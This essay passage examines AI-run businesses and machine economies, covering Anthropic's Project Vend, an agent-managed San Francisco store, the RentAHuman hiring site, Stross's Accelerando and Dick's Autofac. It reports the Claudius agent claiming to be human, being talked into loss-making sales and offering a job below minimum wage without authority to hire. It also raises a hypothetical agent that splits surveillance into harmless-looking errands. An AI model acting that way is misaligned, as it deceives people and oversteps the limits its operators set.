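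It is harder to say whether the followers also decide what the program is for. *A New Hegemonic Hope* (Giguère, 2013) quotes Loki, the most powerful follower, telling Philips that they don't obey the program "like automatons" and that the darknet only reflects the people in it. Loki's power gives him a motive to say so. But when he attacks civilians, other members give him many bad ratings. A digital figure that the members created, modelled on a dead FBI agent, asks him to stop, and when he refuses, it demotes him from level 56 to level 10. Members can also set tasks for each other, and Suarez says that the program judges success by their votes. Suarez at least offers a method for members to exert control, while Brain never explains how a billion shareholders would control their referees in *Manna*.

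He also says that the system will kill anyone who tries to wreck it. At the end, Sobol offers to give up the program's power, and a representative of the people says that the program should carry on (Hibbert, 2012, *Daemon & Freedom*). The representative is Pete Sebeck, a detective whom nobody elected and whom the program picked against his will in the first book. The residents of Greeley may be well served, and they have some say in how the network treats them, but they have never voted on whether to keep the program.

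Suarez told Time that he wanted readers to start with a frightening villain and then wonder whether it was preventing something worse. He added that the book was "not a how-to manual".

### Claudius, the shopkeeper

The scenes Suarez cut would have resembled what happened when the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, was an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps using tools, accounts or money. According to its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, built the equipment and kept the fridge stocked.

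In the first phase, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Anthropic credited Claudius with finding suppliers of unusual goods, but concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and let Claudius see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also required Claudius to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most useful changes.

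A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive, with much less success. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" through the night.

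Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire. Anthropic suspects that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them bargain like a friend who wants to be nice. Sobol's program doesn't try to be nice, so people can't exploit it in this way.

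Claudius needed a person's approval to spend money, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Anthropic handed a version to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Luna, the employer

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna manages the staff by phone, email and security camera.

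SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found on a visit that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September and that sales were far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate, about $8,000 a month, the rest will last less than eight months. The reporter bought a root beer by telephone from Luna, which misinterpreted his request as one for a lollipop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. If so, the $40,000 may have been well spent on advertising, but the shop's results are poor evidence that an agent can run a business.

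The dismissal was also less significant than these headlines suggest. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna sent warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. It then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it out. In *Manna*, by contrast, Steven Canis lost his job the third time he was late.

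Felix Carson, a clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and Luna, the AI, had a checklist. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. He still calls it a decent manager because it is flexible when people need time off.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. The fifteen businesses listed include Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs. All fifteen are at a loss. Together they have made 12 sales and lost $2,742, and ten have sold nothing. New businesses often lose money at first, and these sums are small, so the results are weak evidence of what stronger models could do with more time.

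### Agents that hire strangers

Sobol's program finds its workers through games. Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman, which its founders built in a day and a half, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent searches profiles by skill, place and price, posts a task and pays when somebody has done it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) lists tasks such as checking that a shop exists and watering a tree that looks dry.

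RentAHuman has many more workers than jobs. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that the site early on claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. A $40 errand to collect a parcel drew 30 applicants and still went undone. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. By July the site claimed 776,000 sign-ups.

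One founder says in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* that the company had 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks, or four cents per user. The company has since tried an AI-managed laundromat and expects AI to create more work for people, though so far it has shown only that many people want such work.

JURIST raises a concern about tasks that hide their purpose. An agent could divide the surveillance of one person into harmless-looking errands, so that each worker, like the machinist with his bracket, wouldn't see the whole plan. The case is hypothetical, but it wouldn't require a very clever agent.

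### Owners, bank accounts and law

Sobol's program controls its own money and is accountable to no living person. Andon Labs, by contrast, rents Luna's shop and can cancel the card Luna spends from. The lab also formally employs the staff on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. In September it began offering Pion, a platform that lets other people hand businesses over to agents with access to email, phones and banking, but those businesses will also need owners.

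An agent cannot be a party to a contract, because the law does not treat it as a person. If a worker on RentAHuman goes unpaid, the claim must be against the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform, and according to JURIST it is unclear which. Payment also depends on institutions outside the agent's control. Built In describes payment in cryptocurrency, but by July JURIST's author found cards and bank transfers in use. The author, a lawyer in Iran, learned while registering that paid tasks were not available in Iran.

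In 1986, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a way around some of this. JURIST retells his story of a company that replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and then buys back all its own shares, so that it has no owner. Stross's *Accelerando* is also full of companies that run themselves. Dan-Cohen thought corporate law would allow his ownerless company, but Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. A company could appoint someone who signs whatever the software recommends, but that person would still owe legal duties to the company and so would have a good reason to read the recommendations before signing.

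## Why can people no longer take part in the economy of Accelerando?

Delaware's rule about directors protects people only as long as a person can understand what he signs. *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) describes an economy in which no person can. The novel is nine linked stories about one family. It opens early in this century, with Manfred Macx wandering round Amsterdam and giving strangers ideas that make them rich. About sixty years later, his grandson Sirhan lives in a city that floats in the clouds of Saturn. Closer to the sun, posthuman minds trade under Economics 2.0 and take planets apart to build computers. Manfred's former wife Pamela calls these minds the Vile Offspring.

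### Manfred's free companies

Manfred patents inventions and signs the rights over to a foundation that lets everyone use them. Grateful people look after him in return. A consumer group pays for his hotel, a Scottish band pays for his travel pass, and law firms file his patents for free. The American tax authorities investigate him constantly because they can't believe anybody lives like this without racketeering.

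*Speculations on the Future of Economic Models in the Wake of Trans/Posthuman* (Marszalski, 2021) connects these habits with "agalmics", Robert Levin's term for the study of goods that are not scarce. A programmer who gives a program away also benefits, because its users report faults. Manfred expects almost everything to become as plentiful as software, and he tells Pamela that within a decade nobody will have to worry about allocating resources. But somebody still has to build and clean a hotel room, whereas copying a program costs almost nothing. Manfred can ignore money because other people pay his bills.

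The news on his glasses includes an early case of an economy outgrowing people. The US government has broken up Microsoft, and the pieces have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so quickly that the tax office can't keep track of them. By the time a tax demand arrives, the company it names no longer exists. The same staff, who have probably not noticed the changes, still write the same software in the same cubicles in Mumbai.

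In the second story, Manfred goes to Rome to "set the companies free", as Stross puts it, and to break the Italian state. He designs a planning system for the Italian communists, made up of a network of companies with no people in them. Software would move resources between these companies according to a plan, while foreign traders would deal with them like any other firm. Marszalski considers this more a thought exercise than a real alternative to markets.

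Planning a whole economy by computer is hard. In a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi showed that with standard methods, doubling the number of products makes the calculation take about eleven times as long. He also pointed out that people would first have to agree on what the plan should achieve. Faster computers help with the calculation but don't resolve disagreements about aims.

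Manfred meant his companies to serve people, but within a few years his daughter Amber is working for a financial instrument. She escapes from Pamela as a child through a chain of companies he has set up, and goes to work near Jupiter. At eleven she already owes several million euros to a "self-propelled options web that owns her", an arrangement the narrator says is not exactly slavery. (An option is the right to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.)

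### Minds as money

Amber later rules a small kingdom near Jupiter. She and her crew copy their minds into software and send these copies, called uploads, to a distant star in a ship the size of a drinks can. There the uploads find an alien router, a gateway to a larger network, and go through it hoping to trade.

Amber wakes in a simulated bedroom, where a translucent copy of herself, speaking for the local powers, tells her that it has banked her "against future options trades in human species futures". Aineko, the family's artificially intelligent cat, explains that the civilisation that built the place has gone and that what Stross calls a corporate ecosphere has taken over. Legal instruments breed there, rob passing minds and spend those minds as currency.

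This network runs on a Matrioshka brain, a set of computer shells around a star, each powered by the waste heat of the shell inside it. It has several hundred billion times the capacity of human civilisation before the uploads, yet Amber's companion Pierre finds that matter and bandwidth are still scarce. Signals take time to travel, so anyone who moves away from the centre falls behind on the news. Manfred had expected better technology to end competition over scarce resources, but here it has only changed what everyone competes for.

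Amber escapes by defrauding the corporations. She offers them an entire human nation in return for an open route home, but the nation is a simulated Iranian city full of hollow figures, which her crew have made livelier by moving local parasites into them. The translucent copy first objects that it can't pay her, since she is its money, but then accepts. A rogue financial instrument that is hiding from its creditors powers the journey in exchange for a place on the ship. It is called the Slug because it has disguised itself as an extinct alien mollusc.

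People can cheat these corporations when they sell something the buyers can't check. But the humans who do this need help from the cat and the Slug, and Amber wakes up as a bank deposit held by someone else.

On the way home, Amber wonders whether the builders of the network created companies that eventually spent their creators. She says of complex systems for allocating resources, "If you don't jump to get out of their way, they'll reallocate you." Pierre suggests that the aliens bought luxuries from the network and paid with their own minds. They both call this speculation. Amber later repeats it as if it were a general law of civilisations, but the crew never met the builders or found out what happened to them.

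### How Economics 2.0 spreads

While Amber's copy is away, minds in the inner solar system devise a new theory of wealth called Economics 2.0. Stross says it allocates resources better than the free market because it has no "local minima". Someone walking downhill in fog will stop in the first hollow, even if there is a deeper valley over the next ridge. A firm that improves by small steps can get stuck in the same way. Markets deal with this by letting people start thousands of new firms, most of which fail. Economics 2.0 finds better solutions without those failures.

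Companies and group minds that adopt Economics 2.0 trade best with each other, so each new member gives outsiders another reason to join. Telephones spread the same way, and households without one found it increasingly hard to reach their friends.

The version of Amber who stayed at home joins the new system late, partly because her husband Sadeq, a Muslim cleric, worries about reconciling it with Islamic finance. Their kingdom imports minds and exports energy, which it takes from the orbital motion of a small moon. Under the new system, its exports buy much less. Importing minds becomes so expensive that the couple have a child, Sirhan, partly to populate the kingdom. The kingdom goes bankrupt and later falls into Jupiter.

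They were poor because they sold energy to traders who no longer wanted much of it from them. A country that exports one mineral can suffer the same way when its customers switch to something else. No law excluded them, and up to this point being human was not the problem.

### What replaces money

Stross never describes a complete trade under Economics 2.0, but he gives two short accounts of what traders use instead of ordinary money. In one, the cat explains that ordinary money puts one layer between the things people exchange, and options put several. Economics 2.0 replaces both with an "insanely baroque" framework built from the traders' desires and the value they place on their experiences.

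| | What changes hands | What a trader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Barter | A loaf for a lettuce | Whether the other person wants a loaf |
| Money | A loaf for $4 | The price |
| Option | The right to buy a loaf for $4 next month | How the price might move |
| Economics 2.0 | Claims that depend on what each trader wants and experiences | Probably the other trader's wants, in detail |

The last row is partly guesswork. But if a claim's value depends on somebody's desires, a trader who can't predict those desires doesn't know what the claim is worth.

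The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices save people from needing such knowledge. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without having to find out why. A thousand traders with money can all use the same list of prices. If each had to keep a model of every other, they would need 999,000 models between them.

People who could read each other's wants could make deals that they might otherwise miss. Suppose a woman would pay up to $50 for a quiet evening, and her neighbour would put away his trumpet for $10. A deal would leave them $40 better off in total, but they may never make it, because both have a reason to hide what they would accept. If each could read the other's wants, they would agree at once. If only the neighbour can read hers, he will ask for $49.99, and she will gain one cent.

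The novel gives a comic example at a party on Saturn, where Sirhan makes awkward conversation with a historian named Rita while temporary copies of their minds try out a relationship in the background. Within seconds he receives a memory of waking up beside her after a year of marriage, and he runs away in horror. Sirhan and Rita are still recognisably human, so this is presumably a crude version of what the Vile Offspring do.

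Sirhan gives the other account. He says that money in the new economy is "quantized originality", meaning measured amounts of whatever lets one mind outmanoeuvre another. This fits fairly well with the cat's account, though the two sound different. If all the traders have good models of each other, an advantage can come only from something those models don't predict. That would also explain why the aliens spend foreign minds as money, and why corporate bailiffs who believe Amber's cat contains a unique secret chase her across the solar system.

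Sirhan plans to earn a living in this market by storing every human experience since the technology changed and selling the archive to later intelligences as history. He also wants to let people live out many simulated careers and keep the one that sells best. But the Vile Offspring are already exploring all possible human experiences. In a few minutes, a gram of matter in the asteroid belt can simulate every life a person might have led, so Sirhan's customers could make his product more cheaply than he can deliver it.

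### Giving up a human mind

Some people tried to join by uploading their minds, expecting a boom because they could copy themselves and think faster than they had in their bodies. Sirhan says their labour became a "permanently deflating commodity", one whose price keeps falling. A thousand copies of a songwriter can write more songs, but they have all heard the same music and had the same childhood, so copying adds little of the originality that the market pays for.

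Retraining would not help, because "you can't retrain as a seagull". A person can add software that takes full advantage of Economics 2.0, but Sirhan says the result, though very efficient at trading, is no longer a person, because the software replaces the thread of consciousness with a log of bids and requests between various agents.

Stross leaves out the steps in between, but we can imagine them. Suppose a woman installs a program to work out what each hour of her day is worth. It finds that she turns down good offers because she visits her mother on Sundays. Since desires are traded in this market, the program can improve her results by changing what she wants, and she stops visiting. Each change makes her richer, but after enough of them the person who wanted to be rich no longer exists. Amber's captor in the alien network argues something similar more bluntly, calling individuality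 "an unnecessary barrier to information transfer".

This is the most original idea in the novel, but it doesn't explain why a person must do the trading herself. Anyone with a pension fund already owns part of many companies they couldn't manage. In the novel, an old trust fund, apparently set up by Manfred, revives after decades and pays for new bodies for Amber's crew. Sirhan says no unaltered human knows how to invest in Economics 2.0, but that would matter less if an honest agent could invest for them and a court could enforce their claims.

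### Too slow, too easy to cheat, or in the way

Speed alone does not explain why people lose their place in the economy, because uploaded people can run fast too and still lose theirs. The economy has sped up, though. The bailiffs who come for the cat are limited liability companies that settle their accounts every hour, 8,760 times as often as the earliest accounting, which followed the yearly harvest.

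People still set the rules for fast markets today. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by more than 5 per cent in a few minutes. An automatic five-second pause, which one futures exchange had built into its rules, helped stop the fall.

The danger of fraud has much more support in the text. New arrivals on Saturn receive a guide that lists things which are legal but stupid, including signing financial contracts with users of Economics 2.0 and giving bank details to the son of a Nigerian minister. Even the cat, which is far cleverer than any human, distrusts such deals.

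Economics 2.0 can't protect its own members from fraud. Pamela gives the bailiffs the Slug disguised as Aineko, the cat, and they accept it. The Slug is roughly a pyramid scheme that infects financial systems, and Aineko predicts a bubble and a crash within twelve hours. The narrator later reports that the Slug's arrival forced the whole economy into an arms race. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that these traders deal with each other optimally. Perhaps they are very good at satisfying the wants they are told about but much worse at detecting lies.

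People could avoid being cheated by refusing to sign anything, but they cannot escape the competition for matter and energy, which is the main reason they have to leave. Energy brokers break up Mercury. Stross writes that the uploads and AIs are hungry for material, and that people with bodies make "notoriously poor use" of the silicon and rare elements on Earth. Later, the growing shells of computers block so much sunlight that plants on Earth starve.

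The people of Earth cannot grow rich by renting out the planet, because no court will enforce their ownership of it. The guide on Saturn also lists "buying title to bridges, skyscrapers, spacecraft, planets" among the stupid things to do, and Sirhan says that anybody who dislikes the law can buy a different legal system off the shelf. If ownership were enforced, a farmer whose field earns $1,000 a year but would be worth $1 million a year as computers could rent it out and live in luxury somewhere else.

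Pamela thinks what happened on Earth resembled ethnic cleansing, in which the powerful first crowd people they consider worthless into a ghetto and then decide that "bullets are cheaper than bread". She remembers forced conversions, and hunger in the middle of plenty. She is bitter towards posthumans, and Stross does not show these events, but nobody at the table corrects her facts. If she is right, force caused much of what Sirhan attributes to economics.

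### Trading among themselves on Saturn

People who can't trade with the Vile Offspring still trade with each other for a while. On Saturn, food, air, housing and monster trucks are free. People use ordinary money for fashionable or copyrighted goods, and Amber buys campaign clothes from a shop with human staff. Newcomers usually have no skills that anyone will pay for, so guilds and cooperatives offer training and loans. The guide calls this society richer than any its readers have heard of, but a poverty-stricken backwater compared with its neighbours.

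These people live far better than the residents of Terrafoam in *Manna*, although they can no longer take part in the main economy. Nothing suggests that their own market would fail if others left it alone. Comparative advantage might even let them gain from trade with their neighbours, if they could trust the contracts.

They live on Saturn because nobody else has much use for it yet. Stross says that gas giants take thousands of years to dismantle, where small planets take decades. Physics broadly supports him. Treating each planet as a uniform ball, the energy needed to pull it apart against its own gravity equals the following amounts of the sun's total output:

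| Planet | Sunlight needed |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 1.3 hours |
| Earth | 7 days |
| Saturn | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 170 years |

The Vile Offspring can't capture all of the sun's light or use it perfectly, so the work takes them much longer, but they would still take Earth apart before Saturn because it requires much less energy. This gives the refugees at Saturn more time but no right to stay, and Amber runs for office on a promise to build a starship and leave.

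People on Saturn can also be pursued for old debts. The courts hold a copied person liable for what her other copies owe, to stop people from escaping bankruptcy by dying temporarily. Interest accrues according to the time that passes at home, so when Amber returns after twenty-eight years away, she owes a fortune for another copy's debts. Corporations in Economics 2.0 have bought these debts, which gives them a legal excuse to go after her memories, even though she had stayed out of that economy entirely.

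The refugees ban limited liability companies, and the guide explains why by referring readers to its entry on the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtook human intelligence. The ban is a sensible precaution against creating new bailiffs at home, but it doesn't stop the ones already in orbit. The refugees also let Aineko run the city, so they depend on one superhuman mind to protect them from the others.

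### Dodos and slow AI

Stross explained in a 2013 blog post, *Crib Sheet: Accelerando*, that competition in the novel has gone so far that people can no longer keep up and become prey, "like the dodo". He was annoyed that readers thought the novel was cheerful. He added that Aineko is not a lovable pet, and has a cat's body because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are talking to a furry toy.

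Sailors ate dodos, and the rats and pigs that came on the ships ate the dodos' eggs. The comparison to dodos therefore fits the dismantling of Earth better than it fits Sirhan's talk of obsolete skills, because dodos had something others could take, while a worker with obsolete skills has nothing others want.

Stross generalised the idea in "Dude, you broke the future", a December 2017 talk to the Chaos Communication Congress in Leipzig. He called corporations old, slow AIs. Philosophers worry about a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. Stross thought this had already happened in a milder form, since a company pursues its goal regardless of what individual employees want, and replaces those who get in the way. He described the carmaker Tesla as a machine for maximising batteries.

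The comparison explains why the villains in *Accelerando* are companies and not robots, but it is less helpful for judging how dangerous real companies are. A company today relies on its staff to think, so it can't do anything that no employee can do, and it stops if they all stop working. Regulators can also read its contracts, though this may take them a year. In the novel, software has replaced the staff, and accounts are hourly, so regulators no longer have that much time. Manfred's unmanned companies, which he was proud of, were an early step towards this.

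*Accelerando II*, an essay on the novel, reads it as a Swiftian satire of the economic trends of its day. During the five years Stross spent on the book, internet shares crashed and the energy company Enron collapsed with much of its debt hidden in companies it had created. The Slug, which may be an entire junk bond market pretending to be a mollusc, makes good sense as a joke about that period but is weaker as a forecast.

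Marszalski takes the forecast more seriously. He compares the novel with *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that competition would favour minds that do nothing but work over minds that enjoy jokes, love, games and food. Sirhan's log of bids fits this comparison well. Marszalski also argues that energy and computing power are no longer scarce under Economics 2.0. This is harder to accept, because the Vile Offspring plan to use up Earth to fill a gap in their shells.

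He then compares the colony on Saturn to what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top. Bostrom wanted such an order to restrain competition, but the colony restrains only its own citizens, not the Vile Offspring, who were the problem.

### Would there be an economy at all?

The forum post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* finds the broad strokes of the novel still fairly reasonable but disputes a more basic premise. The novel assumes that power stays divided among many parties, who can defend themselves well enough to keep something like a normal economy going while AI overtakes people. The post considers this unlikely.

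If a single AI or government gained control early, it would not need Economics 2.0, because it could allocate matter and energy by giving orders, as a firm does inside its own factory. People would still have no say, but the reason would be political, so learning to trade better would not help them. Stross's story depends on competition among many rivals to push each of them further than it might have chosen to go.

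Stross has doubts about the minds in his novel. In his 2011 blog post *Three Arguments Against the Singularity*, he argued that people want clever tools and have little reason to build machines with desires of their own. He did not want a self-driving car that argued about where to go. Yet *Accelerando* suggests how such machines might come about anyway. Manfred sets free some companies that own themselves because he thinks it is a good idea, even though nobody in Amsterdam needs them.

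## Could machines go on producing and trading after human extinction?

Manfred's companies could in principle keep trading after their last human customer died, as long as something kept their computers running. In Ray Bradbury's story *There Will Come Soft Rains* (1950), an automated house in Allendale, California, has no such support but goes on serving a family that a nuclear bomb has killed. The version in *The Martian Chronicles* is set in August 2026. The stove cooks breakfast for four, nobody comes, and the house scrapes the eggs into the sink. Later it sets out bridge tables, runs the baths and lights a cigar. A voice from the kitchen ceiling announces that the water, gas and light bills are due.

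Nobody will pay the house's bills, and Bradbury doesn't explain who is still generating its electricity. The house can clean itself with robot mice, but it can't mend a window. One night a falling branch breaks the kitchen window and spills cleaning fluid over the stove, which starts a fire. The sprinklers hold it back until the water tank is empty, and by morning only one wall is standing.

Bradbury's house has only a rule for what to make, in the form of a timetable. To last longer, machines would also need a supply of energy, a way to repair themselves and, because repaired machines wear out too, a way to copy every part they contain. To trade, they would need enforceable claims as well, such as a title to a mine or a promise of payment that the other side will keep.

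In Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Service Model* (2024), a robot valet named Charles cuts his master's throat while shaving him and has no idea why. He sets off to find another household in a country where most people have gone and the robots are breaking down. Some people are still alive, but few of them need a valet. Charles can still walk, talk and iron a shirt, but every task on his list requires somebody to serve. Even before the murder, he was checking his master's travel plans although his master no longer travelled.

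### Trying to stop the factories in *Autofac*

The factories in Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" come much closer to meeting the conditions, although people are still alive in the story. *Galaxy* published it in November 1955, and the text is on Fandom's page *Autofac (short story)*. Early in a world war, an Institute of Applied Cybernetics set up a network of underground automatic factories to supply the population. Five years later, the war is over, but none of the survivors knows how to communicate this to the factories. Trucks still deliver food, clothes and razor blades to the settlements. The network has already used up half a dozen minerals, and the survivors want to take over production before the remaining raw materials run out.

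A man named O'Neill leads the attempts. He and two others smash a delivery in front of the truck, which unloads an identical one. They put the second load back on the truck, and it tips the cartons onto the road again. The truck is instructed to leave goods with the settlement, so destroying or returning them only makes it deliver them again.

Next they taste the milk, spit it out and curse. They receive a complaint form with boxes for defects such as sour, rancid and cracked. O'Neill expects the factory to test for any defect on the list and find none, so he has a companion write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", which means nothing. The factory has no test for that and sends a talking machine to ask about it.

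O'Neill tells this representative that a pizzled product is one nobody needs any more. It answers that people need milk, there are no cows, and the network has all the equipment to make a substitute. The survivors offer to run the equipment themselves. The representative replies that the network will begin to shut down only when its output "merely duplicates outside production", and that its sampling has found none.

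An engineer in wartime might well have written this rule to avoid cutting off food before people could feed themselves. But the network keeps the machines because the survivors aren't making milk, which they can't do without the machines. One survivor smashes the representative with a steel pipe, but a repair team carts away the pieces and a second representative walks in.

The survivors may have had a slower way out, which was to replace the network's products one at a time, starting with something simple such as wheat or rough cloth. The representative says the network will supply milk until the community finds another source, which suggests that it treats each product separately. But people outside the factories' reach are already trying to rebuild a town with their bare hands, and they are starving, so it's understandable that O'Neill looks for something quicker.

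The second representative complains that raw materials are running low. The Detroit and Pittsburgh factories are both short of tungsten, so the survivors strip it from surgical tools, switches and magnets all over the settlements and pile it up at a point equally far from both. Pittsburgh's carts arrive first and start loading. Detroit's machines ram them, and both factories bring in guns and soon look for allies. All deliveries to the settlements stop.

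This attempt succeeds too well. More than a year later, the settlements have horse-drawn carts, ragged wheat and homespun clothes, and O'Neill is no longer sure it was worth it. A flying bomb from San Francisco wrecks the Kansas City factory after following an ore cart through its door. O'Neill climbs down to look for machinery he can use and finds a sealed level at the bottom still working, firing small metal pellets into the sky. Each pellet contains microscopic machines that build a miniature copy of the factory wherever they land.

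Dick's network of factories can produce without people, but it can't trade. Each factory normally has its own territory, and the search teams of different factories ignore each other. They have no prices and no procedure for sharing a find. Detroit might have offered Pittsburgh some nickel for half the tungsten, which would have left both better off than the war that destroyed them.

It is less clear what the network would do if everyone died. With no one left to produce anything, the condition for shutting down would never be met. No one would need milk either, so the factories might stop the deliveries and go on mining, or they might keep leaving milk outside empty houses. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had been wondering whether fully automated factories would begin to show the survival instinct of living things. The sealed level fits this idea because it is set to carry on after the rest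 of the factory has gone.

### Closure: how much of itself can a factory make?

Dick's pellets leave out the hardest part of the problem, which a group of engineers worked on in the summer of 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), reports the results of their ten-week NASA study at the University of Santa Clara. One team designed a factory that would build copies of itself out of lunar soil. Freitas (1981) describes a version that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes a remark that the idea had "acid-tongued opponents as well as supporters".

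The team's main test was closure, the share of its own parts that a system can make. The chapter's section on *Feasibility* applies the same idea to energy and information, because a factory that needs instructions from Earth is not self-sufficient either. A factory must also make enough of each part, and fast enough. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamins", and most are light and hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

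A closure of 96 per cent, meaning that a factory can make all but 4 per cent of its own mass, would not help much after human extinction. Suppose a 100-ton factory can build one copy of itself a year, and each copy needs 4 tons of "vitamins", the parts and materials the factory cannot make. If people left 100 tons of vitamins in store, that would be enough for 25 copies.

| Year | Factories at the start | New factories | Vitamins left at the end |
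|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 tons |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 88 tons |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 72 tons |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 40 tons |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

Growth stops in the sixth year, however much sunlight and soil there is. Then the chips and bearings in the 26 factories start to fail, and nothing can replace them.

Raising closure to 100 per cent can make copying very slow. Industry uses 84 chemical elements, and the NASA team worked out that its factory could in principle extract all of them from lunar soil. But some are so rare there that the factory would have to dig through an enormous amount of soil to get a little, and making one copy would take a century or more. The team therefore designed machines that did without most of the rare elements, which brought the time down to about a year. Dick's factories would have needed a similar redesign to cope with their shortage of tungsten.

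The lunar factory was meant to depend on people. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), NASA's summary of the chapter, describes it as remotely controlled and reprogrammable, so people on Earth would have told it what to make and when to stop. The team hoped to see one on the Moon early in the twenty-first century. A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), starts with simple machines that can't copy themselves and, over several generations, increases how much of their own hardware they can make. According to the paper, most of the work still needed would be in robotics and additive manufacturing (3D printing).

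### Automated factories in 2026

No factory in 2026 can make all its own parts, but many can run for a while with nobody inside. Since 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots near Mount Fuji, leaving them unattended for up to 30 days at a time. In 2024, Xiaomi opened a plant in Beijing that assembles phones around the clock with very few workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of that year. In 2025, the Chinese firm UBTech showed a humanoid robot that changes its own battery.

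These factories resemble Bradbury's house more than they seem to, because they assemble parts that other companies' factories deliver. Chips depend the most on outside suppliers. The most advanced ones require a lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and each machine has more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. RepRap, an open-source 3D printer from the 2000s, is far less dependent. It can print roughly half of its own parts, not counting the screws, but somebody has to buy the motors and electronics and put the printer together.

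If people disappeared tomorrow, automated production would probably stop within weeks, as power stations ran out of fuel and warehouses ran out of parts. This is an engineering problem, though, and nothing in physics rules out machines that make everything they need to keep running and replace themselves, as plants do with soil, air and sunlight.

### Machines without an economy

Plants also evolve, and machines that copied themselves imperfectly might do the same. In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a starship lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to the crew of its sister ship. One scientist guesses that an alien ship left robots there millions of years ago, and that they competed for energy and materials until only a few kinds survived. The large, clever machines needed the most energy and materials and died out. The most successful were tiny metal flies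 that live on sunlight. A single fly can do almost nothing, but when threatened, the flies gather into a cloud whose magnetic field wipes the memories of computers and people.

The flies meet the first few conditions better than any other machines in these stories, because they have energy, need hardly any repair, and make more flies. But they produce nothing else and have nothing to trade. In *R.U.R.*, young Rossum deliberately removed the Robots' needs to make them cheap, and on Regis III competition had the same effect without an engineer. Machines that start with factories and contracts might therefore lose them if simpler machines can survive on less.

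### Robots under human law

In Charles Stross's *Saturn's Children* (2008), humans are extinct, but robots have kept nearly all of human society's institutions, including the courts. The narrator, Freya Nakamichi-47, is a robot designed as a courtesan for humans. She was switched on a century after they died out, so she does menial jobs.

In Charles Stross's novel *Saturn's Children*, robots are property under the laws that humans left behind. The Bookbag's *Saturn's Children by Charles Stross* points out that robots can have legal personhood only in the way companies do. A robot can get round the law by setting up a company that owns her and running it, but if the company is bought or goes bankrupt, whoever takes it over also owns her. According to Kara.Reviews' *Saturn's Children*, energy is the most important commodity in this economy, and robots who can't pay for it sell themselves. A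 rich minority of robots, the aristos, own most of the others.

*I Feel an Attack of Constitutional Law Coming on…* (2009) compares Stross's aristos, who use rules that humans wrote to benefit themselves to own other robots, with an episode in American history. After the Civil War, the United States amended its constitution to protect freed slaves, and later in the century judges used the amendments to protect corporations.

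This is a believable way for human law to outlive humans, because the law makes the aristos rich and so gives them a reason to enforce it. But the system is vulnerable because designers built the robots to obey human beings. A single living human could give them all orders, and part of the plot concerns a scheme to breed one.

### Slow money in *Neptune's Brood*

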